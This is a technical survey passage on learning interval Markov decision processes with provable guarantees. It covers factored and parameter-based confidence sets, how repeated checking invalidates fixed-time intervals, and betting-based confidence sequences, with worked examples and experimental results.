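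Most of the gain comes from reusing observations, although they motivate the method by the need to split the error budget among so many transitions. Every time step shows how all ten computers behaved, and an observation of one computer is useful whatever the distant ones were doing. The flat model uses that observation only for the state the entire network was in. Splitting the budget among fewer intervals explains only a small part of the gain. With a budget of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.7 times as much data for 9.3 million intervals as for 160, the number of outcomes for the 80 combinations.

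Planning is the difficult part. Nature now chooses a distribution for each component, and the joint probabilities are products of these choices, so the inner problem of the robust Bellman equation is no longer linear. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case always lies at a combination of corners, where each component's distribution is an extreme point of its own set. If all components but one are fixed, the expected value is linear in the remaining one, so nature can always move it to a corner without weakening the worst case. Trying all combinations gives the exact answer, but their number grows very quickly.

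A faster method is to multiply the intervals. Suppose robot A succeeds with a probability in [0.2, 0.6] and robot B, independently, with one in [0.1, 0.3]:

| Outcome | Interval from multiplication |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | [0.02, 0.18] |
| Only A succeeds | [0.14, 0.54] |
| Only B succeeds | [0.04, 0.24] |
| Both fail | [0.28, 0.72] |

If the owner needs only B to succeed, the worst case should be 0.1. But the lower ends for the two outcomes in which B succeeds are 0.02 and 0.04, and the other two intervals are wide enough to hold the remaining 0.94, so the forecast is 0.06. The first lower end assumes that A is at its worst and the second that A is at its best, which can't both be true.

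McCormick envelopes prevent most such contradictions. They keep the individual probabilities p and q in the problem and limit the product h = pq with linear inequalities. For example, p ≥ 0.2 and q ≥ 0.1 imply that (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) ≥ 0, and therefore

h ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02.

The other combinations of bounds give three similar inequalities. All are linear, so a standard solver can handle them quickly. In the example, they give the correct worst case of 0.1. They can still allow some impossible distributions, but this only lowers the forecast, so the forecast stays conservative.

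On seven models with a margin of 0.025 around each component probability, the envelopes gave the same values as trying all combinations, to the precision reported. On the aircraft model, the envelopes took 44 seconds, while trying all combinations took 42 minutes. Multiplying the intervals took 6 seconds but lowered the robust value from 0.73 to 0.65.

For learning, Schnitzer and colleagues ran a flat learner for a million trajectories of fixed length and counted how many trajectories the factored methods needed to guarantee the same value:

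| Model | Guaranteed value | Multiplied intervals | McCormick envelopes | Saving with envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.50 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 17-fold |
| Frozen lake (minimise steps) | 72.84 | 36,000 | 16,000 | 63-fold |
| Stock trading | 3.90 | 150,000 | 70,000 | 14-fold |
| Computer network | 35.34 | 45,000 | 13,000 | 77-fold |
| Two drones | 0.07 | 21,000 | 1,300 | 769-fold |

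The saving for the drones is less impressive than it looks, because after a million trajectories the flat learner could guarantee only a 7% chance of success, and that was all the factored learner had to match.

All these savings depend on the components being independent. Suppose a service needs at least one of two computers, and each fails with a probability somewhere in [0.05, 0.15]. In the factored worst case, both fail with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, so the forecast probability that the service works is 0.9775. If the computers fail only in power cuts, which hit both at once with probability 0.1, the true value is 0.9. Both intervals are correct, but the forecast is too high, and more data on each computer would not reveal the problem.

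### Projecting intervals into parameter space

Pooling works only for probabilities that are exactly equal. More often, probabilities differ but depend on the same hidden quantities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels, whose reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown. The success probability at each location is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and vary by location.

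The method first pools transitions with the same formula and computes a confidence interval [l, u] for each formula, sharing the error budget among the formulas. Each interval then limits the parameters:

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

With two parameters, each such constraint is a strip in the plane. The confidence region is the overlap of all the strips, and it contains the true parameters if every interval is correct.

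Suppose the rover has transmitted often from its base camp and from a ridge, but never from a crater that only the first channel reaches:

| Location | Success probability | Learned interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base camp | 0.75θ₁ + 0.25θ₂ | [0.68, 0.76] |
| Ridge | 0.25θ₁ + 0.75θ₂ | [0.56, 0.64] |
| Crater | θ₁ | [0, 1] |

θ₁ equals 1.5 times the camp probability minus 0.5 times the ridge probability. Its lowest possible value is 1.5 × 0.68 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.70, and its highest is 1.5 × 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.86. This gives the owner a useful interval for the crater, although the rover has never been there. By the same method, θ₂ lies in [0.46, 0.62]. The possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂) form a parallelogram with corners at (0.74, 0.50), (0.70, 0.62), (0.82, 0.58) and (0.86, 0.46).

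If the rover has to send one message from each location, the worst case is a single point in this region. It is the corner (0.74, 0.50), where the three probabilities are 0.68, 0.56 and 0.74 and their product is 0.282. But a planner can't use this coupled set efficiently in general, because the uncertainty is no longer rectangular and the problem is NP-hard. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace it with larger sets that are easier to handle:

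- **Rectangular relaxation.** Nature may pick a different point in the region for each state and action. The planner has to solve a linear program for every state and action in every sweep, or list the corners of the region in advance.
- **Expression-wise projection.** The planner computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region, which takes two linear programs per formula. The result is an ordinary interval MDP with tighter intervals.
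- **Parameter-wise projection.** The planner computes the range of each parameter, which takes two linear programs per parameter, and then evaluates every formula as if the parameters could vary independently within these ranges.

For the three messages, the sets give these lower ends and forecasts:

| Set | Camp | Ridge | Crater | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled intervals | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
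| Parameter-wise | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.233 |
| Expression-wise | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.267 |
| Rectangular | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.267 |
| Coupled | one point in the region | | | 0.282 |

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the sets are always nested in this order:

pooled intervals ⊇ expression-wise ⊇ rectangular ⊇ coupled.

Every set contains the coupled one, so all the forecasts are conservative whenever the region contains the true parameters. The parameter-wise set also contains the expression-wise one. Compared with the pooled intervals, the parameter-wise set is better for the crater in the example but worse for the camp and the ridge. A planner can keep the tighter interval for each formula, which here gives 0.267 again.

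The expression-wise and rectangular sets can differ only if an action has more than two outcomes. Suppose the rover sends a picture over a randomly chosen channel. The picture arrives in full and is worth 1 with probability 0.5θ₁, arrives in low quality and is worth 0.5 with probability 0.5θ₂, and is otherwise lost. The rectangular worst case is 0.495. The expression-wise worst case is 0.485, because it combines the lowest value of θ₁ with the highest chance of a loss, although no point in the region has both.

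Some formulas contain products of parameters. For example, an underwater glider may drift sideways and lengthwise at once, with a probability that depends on its sensitivity to both currents. These products make the constraints nonlinear, so Schnitzer and colleagues again use McCormick envelopes to enclose them in linear constraints. Narrower parameter ranges give tighter envelopes, so the program alternates between narrowing the ranges and recomputing the envelopes.

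### When no parameters fit the data

The confidence region can be empty. Suppose a boulder blocks part of the signal in the crater, so that only 39% of messages get through. The rover visits the crater and the owner learns the interval [0.34, 0.44]. The data from the camp and the ridge require θ₁ to be at least 0.70, so no pair of reliabilities fits all three intervals.

If the formulas were right, the region would contain the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, so it would be empty with probability at most δ. An empty region is therefore evidence against the assumed formulas, like a significant result in a test at level δ. Ordinary interval learning would accept all three intervals with no sign of a problem.

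When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend falling back on the original intervals. But those intervals already pool transitions with the same formula, and an empty region is a reason to doubt the formulas. Going back to separate counts for each transition is safer.

The formulas can be wrong even when the region isn't empty. If the rover never visits the crater, the data can't reveal the boulder. The forecast for the three messages is still 0.267, but if the true probabilities are 0.72, 0.60 and 0.39, the rover's probability of success is only 0.17.

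A small error in the formulas can also make the results look more precise. Suppose a smaller boulder reduces the crater's true probability to 0.66, and the owner learns the correct interval [0.60, 0.72]. This still overlaps with [0.70, 0.86], so the region isn't empty. But after the projection, the crater's interval is [0.70, 0.72] and the camp's is [0.68, 0.693]. Both exclude the true values, 0.66 and 0.72, although all three original intervals were correct. The region is smallest just before it becomes empty, so a region much narrower than the amount of data would suggest is a reason to suspect the formulas.

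### How much the projection gained

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the sets on six models in three sizes each. The models have between 357 and 1.7 million states, but only two to six parameters. For each model, they sampled 100,000 trajectories with random actions and built all the sets from the same data at a confidence level of 0.999. They then computed the worst and best value that each set allows for the policy that is optimal in the true MDP. One size of each model is enough to show the pattern:

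| Model | States | Distinct formulas | Pooled intervals | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,463 | 721 | 0.670–0.814 | 0.618–0.828 | 0.719–0.767 | 0.725–0.761 |
| Betting game | 13,500 | 2,613 | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 | 25.8–28.7 | 25.8–28.7 |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 643 | 0–0.797 | 0.177–0.833 | 0.488–0.515 | over 2 hours |
| Two betting games | 21,006 | 1,077 | 26.4–40.6 | 29.7–34.5 | 31.1–32.9 | 31.1–32.8 |
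| Customer engagement (cost) | 1,994 | 61 | 38.4–49.3 | 16.6–5,422 | 39.8–45.0 | 39.8–45.0 |
| Glider (travel time) | 357 | 777 | 41.1–44.6 | 42.4–42.9 | 42.5–42.8 | 42.5–42.8 |

The guaranteed forecast is the lower number for the first four models and the higher number for the last two, because in those the agent minimises. The rover's true value is about 0.50. Pooled intervals guarantee nothing for it, presumably because random trajectories rarely or never test some locations, as with the crater. The expression-wise projection guarantees 0.488 from the same trajectories. For a larger glider model with 4,757 states, the projection lowers the guaranteed travel time from 35,254 to 76.

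The expression-wise projection also adds little running time. On the largest aircraft model, with 4.3 million transitions, it took 15 minutes, compared with 11 for pooled intervals and 74 for the rectangular relaxation. It struggles with models that have very many formulas, and it exceeded the two-hour limit on the largest version of the two betting games, which has 185,209 formulas. The parameter-wise projection finished in 11 minutes on the same model and still raised the guarantee from 13 to 25.4 coins. On the engagement model, however, it allows costs of up to 5,422, because it ignores the links between the five parameters.

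These figures measure how tight the sets are, not how good a policy an agent would learn, since a real agent doesn't know the optimal policy. A second experiment tested learning on smaller models. Each method started with no data and followed its own optimistic policy for up to 100,000 trajectories, rebuilding its model whenever some count had doubled. The rectangular relaxation gave the best guarantees throughout, and it reached a given guarantee with as few as a tenth of the trajectories that pooled intervals needed. The expression-wise projection was almost as good. Part of the gain over pooled intervals may come from better exploration, because each method collected its own data. The rebuilt models each use a confidence level of 0.999, so the guarantee applies to each model separately and not to the whole series.

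The projection still leaves some information unused because it only keeps the parameters that satisfy every interval, without averaging out random errors as pooling does. Suppose the probabilities of 100 transitions are given by slightly different formulas, all close to a single parameter whose value is 0.8, and the agent has tried each transition 100 times. With a total error probability of 0.01, the overlap of the 100 intervals extends about 0.055 to either side of the true value on average. If the formulas were identical, pooling all 10,000 observations would reduce this to about 0.010.

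An alternative is to fit the parameters to all the data at once by least squares and draw an ellipsoid around the estimate. Schnitzer and colleagues tried this and concluded that intervals consistently gave tighter results. In their own figures for the largest aircraft model, however, the ellipsoid gave the tighter expression-wise range (0.768 to 0.844, compared with 0.754 to 0.850 for intervals). This aircraft model has the most formulas, so averaging should help it most.

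### Running the policy instead of learning a model

Someone with a finished policy can test it on fresh rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy, without learning a model. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such rollouts to bound the performance of policies that face many tasks.

Rollouts also fit into the 2024 method for unseen environments. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that their theorem needs only a lower bound on performance in each verification environment, whatever its source. The manufacturer can therefore replace each interval MDP with a count of successful runs. If each bound may be wrong with probability 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins:

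| Runs per environment | Margin below the observed success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.215 |
| 1,000 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

With a million trajectories per environment, the interval MDPs in the 2024 experiments gave guarantees 0.001 below the worst true value for the drone, 0.005 below it for the aircraft and 0.009 below it for the vehicle. Rollouts, which need no model, would have given about as tight a guarantee for the drone and tighter ones for the other two. The bound on the risk would still depend on the number of verification environments in the same way. It would be about 2.2% with 300 environments and 6.5% with 100, regardless of the number of runs in each.

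To learn an interval MDP, the agent has to observe the full state, the next state must depend only on the current state and action, and the owner has to know which transitions are possible. Pooling and projection also require the right formulas. Rollouts need none of these assumptions, so they also work for a robot that steers by camera images. But each fresh run has to end or be cut off, and its result must have a known range.

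If the manufacturer changes the policy, she needs new rollouts, but she can reuse the interval MDPs. If she also used the interval MDPs to choose the new policy, the bounds for the tested environments still hold, but the limit on the risk in new environments doesn't.

If the manufacturer cares only about the average success rate across buildings, she needs only one run in each. With 300 random buildings, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.088 at 99% confidence. But single runs can't show how the risk varies between buildings. If half of them succeed, the robot may have a 50% chance of success in every building, or it may always succeed in half of the buildings and never in the others.

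## Why repeated checking breaks the guarantee, and the repair (2026)

Most of the learners described so far repeatedly update their intervals and their forecast as data arrive. The guarantee behind Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals covers only one update, and Kueffner and colleagues show that it fails when updates are repeated. They list six methods whose published correctness proofs fail because the methods reuse the whole error budget δ at every update. One is by Suilen and colleagues, and two others come from teams that included Weininger or Wienhöft, who both also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

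### One look and many looks

Suppose the owner wants to learn a single probability p, and let I(n) be her interval after n attempts. A fixed-time method guarantees that

for every n, Pr[ p lies in I(n) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

An owner who may stop at any n needs a stronger statement:

Pr[ for every n, p lies in I(n) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

According to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), the key difference between the two statements is the position of "for every". Under the first statement, each n has its own small set of unlucky datasets that lead to a wrong interval. An owner who checks many values of n risks getting a wrong interval from any of these sets.

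Kueffner and colleagues give the example of intervals computed at 100 and 200 attempts. If each misses p exactly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them misses is about 8%. It is less than 10% because both looks share the first 100 attempts, so their errors often coincide. Further looks at equal spacing raise the chance:

| Number of looks | Chance that at least one 95% interval has missed |
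|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance keeps rising towards 100%. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an observed frequency strays from p. Measured in standard errors, the gap repeatedly returns to about √(2 ln ln n). This value grows extremely slowly, from about 2.0 after 1,000 attempts to 2.3 after a million and 3.3 after 10¹⁰⁰, but it has no upper limit. A fixed-time interval extends a fixed number of standard errors to either side, such as 1.96, so the gap eventually exceeds that number and the interval excludes p.

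Kueffner and colleagues prove this for every interval method that always includes the observed frequency and whose maximum width shrinks like 1/√n, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals. For p = 0.5 and any sufficiently small δ, the probability that all the intervals are correct is zero.

### When a lucky streak ends the test

Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an MDP that has one unknown probability, p. The only action in the initial state leads to a second state with probability p and to failure otherwise. The agent always reaches the target from the second state, so the value of the MDP is p. The MDP could describe a lift that has probability p of reaching the top floor, where an unlocked door leads out. A program updates an interval for p after each ride and stops as soon as the interval is narrower than ε.

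Suppose p = 0.85, ε = 0.15 and the program uses 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. Each end may miss with probability 2.5%. So for any number of rides fixed in advance, the lower end, which serves as the forecast, is above 0.85 at most 2.5% of the time. But the program picks the number of rides itself, and two kinds of luck make it stop too soon:

| What happens | Program stops at | Interval | Probability |
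|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | ride 23 | [0.852, 1] | 2.4% |
| One failure, in the first 23 rides | ride 35 | [0.851, 0.999] | 1.4% |

Both intervals exclude 0.85. If two or more rides fail, the program runs for longer and the lower end is below 0.85 when it stops. The forecast is therefore too high with probability 3.8%, which is 1.5 times the limit the owner set. A fixed test of either 23 or 35 rides would have stayed within that limit, but the stopping rule exceeds it because the program can stop with a forecast that is too high at either length.

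*Exact Group Sequential Methods for Estimating a Binomial Proportion* (Chen and Chen, 2013) describes the same mistake in earlier statistical work by Franzén, who assumed that a fixed-sample interval is still valid if sampling stops once the interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Frey, which found that stopping this way can break the guarantee of Clopper-Pearson intervals. This refutes the proofs on their list, because those proofs assume only that each interval is valid at a fixed time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals meet that condition.

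### How much damage the error does

A method can give correct results even if its proof is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a program based on Hoeffding's inequality that reliably fails in practice, and they attribute this to how conservative the inequality is.

Another, simpler reason in the lift example is that the width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of rides, unless the interval is cut off at 0 or 1. The owner could therefore calculate the stopping time before the first ride, so the fixed-time guarantee applies. Larger MDPs lose this protection because the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the value also depends on the outcomes.

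Kueffner and colleagues construct a case in which Hoeffding intervals are certain to fail. The learner never tries the door at the top, so its interval for the door stays at [0, 1]. The interval for the whole trip runs from 0 to the upper end of the lift's interval. If the requested precision ε equals p, the program stops when this upper end first drops below p. The law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that this will happen, so the final interval always excludes the true value.

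The wait for a miss can be very long. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a Hoeffding interval extends 2.7 standard errors to either side. √(2 ln ln n) reaches 2.7 only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts, although chance can produce a miss much earlier.

A rough calculation suggests why ordinary programs can make this error without obvious harm. Suppose p = 0.5 and a tool splits a 5% budget equally between success and failure. A single Hoeffding interval misses about 0.3% of the time. If the tool checks after every attempt from the hundredth to the millionth, the chance of at least one miss is about 12%. If it checks only when the number of attempts has doubled, the chance is about 4%, still within the budget. With p = 0.8, the chance is under 2% even with a check after every attempt. Tools that use tighter intervals have less margin for the error.

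How reliable the final forecast is depends on why learning stopped. If the owner decides beforehand to stop after 10,000 trajectories, checking earlier forecasts doesn't make the final one less reliable, because she would have continued whatever they showed.

Even if the total number of trajectories doesn't depend on the outcomes, the number of attempts at each action does, because an optimistic robot stops trying an action after a run of bad luck. The estimates for abandoned actions therefore tend to be too low. When the goal is to maximise success, this makes the forecast more cautious, but it can also push the upper end of an interval below the true probability, and the robot may then never return to the best action.

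Stopping by hand affects the guarantee if the owner stops because the forecast has just reached a level she likes, but not if she stops because the working day is over. If she watches the forecast, she can hardly prove that it didn't influence her.

The risk is greatest when a program stops as soon as its forecast exceeds a threshold, an option Suilen and colleagues describe for their learner. Suppose the lift works with probability 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5, and the program checks an exact 95% interval a thousand times at equal spacing. The interval's lower end rises above 0.5 at some point in at least 26% of cases, compared with 2.5% for a single check. If the program runs forever, the lower end is certain to rise above 0.5 at some point. The risk is smaller if the true probability is well below the threshold, because more data then soon move the observed frequency away from the threshold.

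### Spreading the budget over time

The simplest repair is to divide the error budget among the looks as well as among the transitions. If the owner plans at most 20 looks, she can give each a twentieth of δ. For δ = 0.01, this widens her Hoeffding intervals by only a quarter.

If the owner doesn't want to limit the number of looks, she needs an infinite series of shares that add up to δ. In the general scheme Kueffner and colleagues describe, she fixes a grid of sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < … and assigns each a share of δ. By the union bound, all the intervals on the grid are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. She can then use the overlap of all the intervals so far, which never gets wider.

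Ashok and colleagues had already done this in 2019 by halving the share in each round. Their proof therefore avoids the mistake, but Kueffner and colleagues found that a bug kept the original program from distributing the budget properly.

Halving is an example of exponential spending. Under polynomial spending, the shares fall more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/i² for look number i, as in MBIE. For this case, the owner multiplies δ by 6/(π²i²). (The formula in the paper's theory section has its constant upside down and would spend 2.7 times the budget, but the shares listed for the experiments are correct.)

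The choice of grid and shares has a large effect on the width. The table gives the half-width of a Hoeffding interval for one transition with δ = 0.01, if the first look comes after 100 attempts:

| Looks | Spending | Width shrinks like | 12,800 attempts | 1,638,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at a preset time | all at once | √(1/n) | 0.0144 | 0.0013 |
| At every doubling | polynomial | √(ln ln n / n) | 0.0197 | 0.0018 |
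| At every doubling | exponential | √(ln n / n) | 0.0206 | 0.0022 |
| Every 100 attempts | polynomial | √(ln n / n) | 0.0246 | 0.0028 |
| Every 100 attempts | exponential | stops shrinking | 0.0606 | 0.0589 |

In the last row, halving the share with each new batch of 100 attempts offsets the information the batch adds, so the half-width does not fall below 0.0589 however long the robot runs.

Doubling with polynomial spending gives the narrowest intervals in the long run, but after the look at 12,800 attempts, the owner can't improve her interval until 25,600. More frequent looks shorten the wait but use up more of the budget. This trade-off arises because the union bound ignores the overlap between looks. It adds the error probabilities at 12,800 and 12,900 attempts in full, although the two intervals share over 99% of their data.

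### Betting against every possible probability

A confidence sequence avoids the trade-off. It gives one interval for each n, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains p. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues developed versions that need few assumptions about the data and whose widths shrink to zero.

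This property is both sufficient and necessary for an owner to stop safely whenever she likes. If all the intervals are correct, the one she stops at is correct too. Conversely, suppose that under every stopping rule that uses only the data so far, the final interval misses p with probability at most δ. Kueffner and colleagues consider the rule "stop at the first interval that misses p". This rule ends in a miss whenever any interval misses, so the chance that any interval ever misses is also at most δ.

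One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for every possible value q of the unknown probability. Each gambler starts with 1 coin and bets against the claim that p = q:

1. Before each attempt, the gambler predicts a success probability u from the earlier attempts.
2. After a success, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by u/q. After a failure, it is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − q).
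3. When the wealth reaches 1/δ, the owner rejects q.

The values she hasn't rejected form the interval. If q is the true probability, the expected multiplier is q·u/q + (1 − q)·(1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1, so the game is fair whatever the prediction u. Statisticians call the wealth in such a game a test martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 coin in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ coins. Otherwise, the gambler could stop on reaching 1/δ and have more than 1 coin on average, which is impossible in a fair game. For δ = 0.01, the owner therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever rejecting the true probability, even if she checks after every attempt.

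Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the betting approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Hoeffding intervals are a special case of this approach, and its performance depends mainly on the betting strategy.

Kueffner and colleagues use one strategy that starts from a beta distribution. With a uniform prior, the prediction after k successes in n attempts is (k + 1)/(n + 2). All the multipliers then combine into a simple formula, and the owner keeps q as long as

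(n + 1) · Pr[ exactly k successes in n attempts, if p = q ] > δ.

This prior can't invalidate the guarantee, because the game stays fair even if the prior is wrong. A wrong prior leads to poor bets, so the gamblers win more slowly and the interval is wider than necessary. In the Bayesian methods described earlier, a wrong prior could make the forecast too high.

Another of the paper's strategies uses the observed frequency so far as its prediction. Taken literally, it doesn't work. If the first attempt succeeds, every gambler predicts success with probability 1 and loses all their wealth at the first failure. They can never win again, so the interval stays at [0, 1]. The program presumably smooths the frequency, since this method did well in the experiments.

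### What validity at all times costs

For the staircase with two ways of climbing, 80% successes everywhere and a total error budget of 0.01, the forecasts are:

| Method | Guarantee covers | 100 attempts each | 10,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 20 estimates | one look | 0.075 | 0.288 |
| Clopper-Pearson, 10 estimates | one look | 0.110 | 0.301 |
| Betting with beta predictions, 10 estimates | every look | 0.077 | 0.289 |

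The true value is 0.328. The owner's forecast is 30% lower after 100 attempts, and 4% lower after 10,000, than it would be with the best method for a single look. But it is no lower than with the Hoeffding intervals that most tools used, because the better statistics make up for the loss from allowing unlimited looks.

Other confidence sequences have a closed formula and are quicker to compute. Stitching, a method of Howard and colleagues, divides the error budget among periods of growing length, as in the doubling scheme, and uses Ville's inequality to cover all the times within each period. The intervals' width shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), the best possible rate for intervals valid at all times.

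All these methods assume that p stays fixed. If the lift wears out, the overlap of old and new intervals can exclude the current probability. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

### Bounding the value without separate intervals

Separate intervals waste information when an action has many successors, because the owner has to divide the error budget among them and the worst case can combine extreme values that are very unlikely to occur together. Kueffner and colleagues therefore propose a single test for the whole distribution.

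Each gambler now bets against a complete distribution over successors. If the gambler predicted the observed successor with probability U and the distribution gives it probability Q, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by U/Q. The owner keeps every distribution whose gambler's wealth hasn't reached 1/δ. To update the value of a state, the planner needs the lowest expected value under any of these distributions.

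With many successors, the set of remaining distributions is hard to describe, but the planner doesn't have to describe it. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if every successor has occurred at least once, the worst distribution gives successor r a probability proportional to

(count of r) / (η + V(r)),

where V(r) is the value of r and η is a single unknown number. A smaller η shifts more probability to the successors with low values. The planner searches for the η at which the gambler's wealth is exactly 1/δ.

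Suppose an action has led to three successors, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, in 50, 30 and 20 of 100 attempts. The average observed value is 0.65. With δ = 0.01 and a uniform prior, the search ends at η ≈ 0.556:

| Successor's value | Observed frequency | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.294 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.373 |
| **Expected value** | **0.65** | **0.480** |

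Three separate intervals built from the same kind of bets, each using a third of the budget, would guarantee only 0.462. The two approaches give the same result when there are two successors and a single estimate.

Kueffner and colleagues call this the value test. Its guarantee holds for all value functions at once, so the planner can choose the policy after seeing the data. Petrik and Russell also tried to protect only the directions that matter, but their guarantee did not cover all value functions at once, and their method needed a trustworthy prior.

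### How the methods compare on single distributions

In their first experiment, Kueffner and colleagues tested the methods on individual actions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors. The probabilities were nearly equal, they increased from one successor to the next, or one successor had half the total probability. For each type, they generated 20 random distributions and drew 100,000 samples from each. They measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the expected value for 40 random sets of successor values.

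The comparison included a Clopper-Pearson interval that uses the whole error budget at a single time as a baseline. The value test was always among the best methods and sometimes gave tighter bounds than this interval, even though its bounds hold at all times. Allowing unlimited checks loosens the value test's bounds, but avoiding a separate estimate for each successor tightens them, so the comparison mixes two effects.

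Methods based on Hoeffding's inequality were again too conservative. Methods with exponentially growing gaps between checks often did well just after a check, then stopped improving until the next one.

### How many samples the repaired learners need

The second experiment tested complete learners on reachability problems with known support. Kueffner and colleagues also changed how the learner divides the budget. Older methods divide it first among the rounds and then among the transitions, whereas the new learner divides it first among the state-action pairs and runs a separate confidence sequence for each. This lets it update its bounds and use them to choose where to explore after every step, instead of waiting for the end of a round.

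The paper reports 320 combinations of model and method, though its tables list 20 methods on 15 models, which makes 300. For each combination, it averages the number of samples needed to reach a requested precision over ten runs. It then divides this average by that of the best method on the same model. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all models, so a score of 4 means that the method typically needed four times as many samples as the best one.

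| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| New, value test | 1.3 |
| New, betting with beta predictions | 1.5 |
| New, Clopper-Pearson on a growing grid, exponential spending | 1.6 |
| New, Hoeffding on a growing grid, exponential spending | 2.7 |
| Older loop, Clopper-Pearson, polynomial spending | 5.9 |
| Older loop, Clopper-Pearson, exponential spending | 19 |
| Older loop, Hoeffding, exponential spending | 22 |
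| The 2019 method of Ashok and colleagues, corrected | 50 |

The paper's headline claim of 50 times fewer samples compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The value test alone needed about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 method (50/1.3).

Part of this difference comes from batch sizes. The 2019 method collects at least 100,000 runs before it first checks its bounds, whereas the other versions of the older loop start with at most a few hundred. The Hoeffding version with exponential spending is statistically similar to the 2019 method but scores 22.

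Most of the remaining gain seems to come from updating the bounds after every step. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and exponential spending, the score falls from 19 in the older loop to 1.6 in the new one. Replacing these intervals with the value test lowers it only to 1.3. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that the continuous updates help the learner concentrate on the parts of the model that matter.

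The value test helps most when actions have several successors. On a model called Evade, with 2.9 successors per action on average, the value test needed about 317,000 samples, compared with 1.35 million for betting on each probability separately and 10 million for the 2019 method. On a network model with 1.2 successors per action, the two betting methods each needed about 20,000 samples.

Kueffner and colleagues stopped every run after 120 seconds. They counted a timeout as twice the number of samples that the worst method needed on that model, so the scores partly depend on computing speed and on this convention. The value test timed out on one model, a random grid with 1,000 states, and was counted as needing about 13 times as many samples as the best method there. Without this model, its score would be 1.1. The value test's slower calculations matter little if each sample requires a real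 robot to climb stairs, but could matter if the samples come from a fast simulator.

The time limit also restricted the experiment to undemanding goals. For most models, the learner had to reach only 90% confidence. The requested precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, and in the wireless network with a deadline, a learner could stop once it knew the success probability to within 0.9. The scores therefore show how quickly the methods reach a rough guarantee on many of these models, and are weaker evidence about how quickly they produce a forecast close to the true value.
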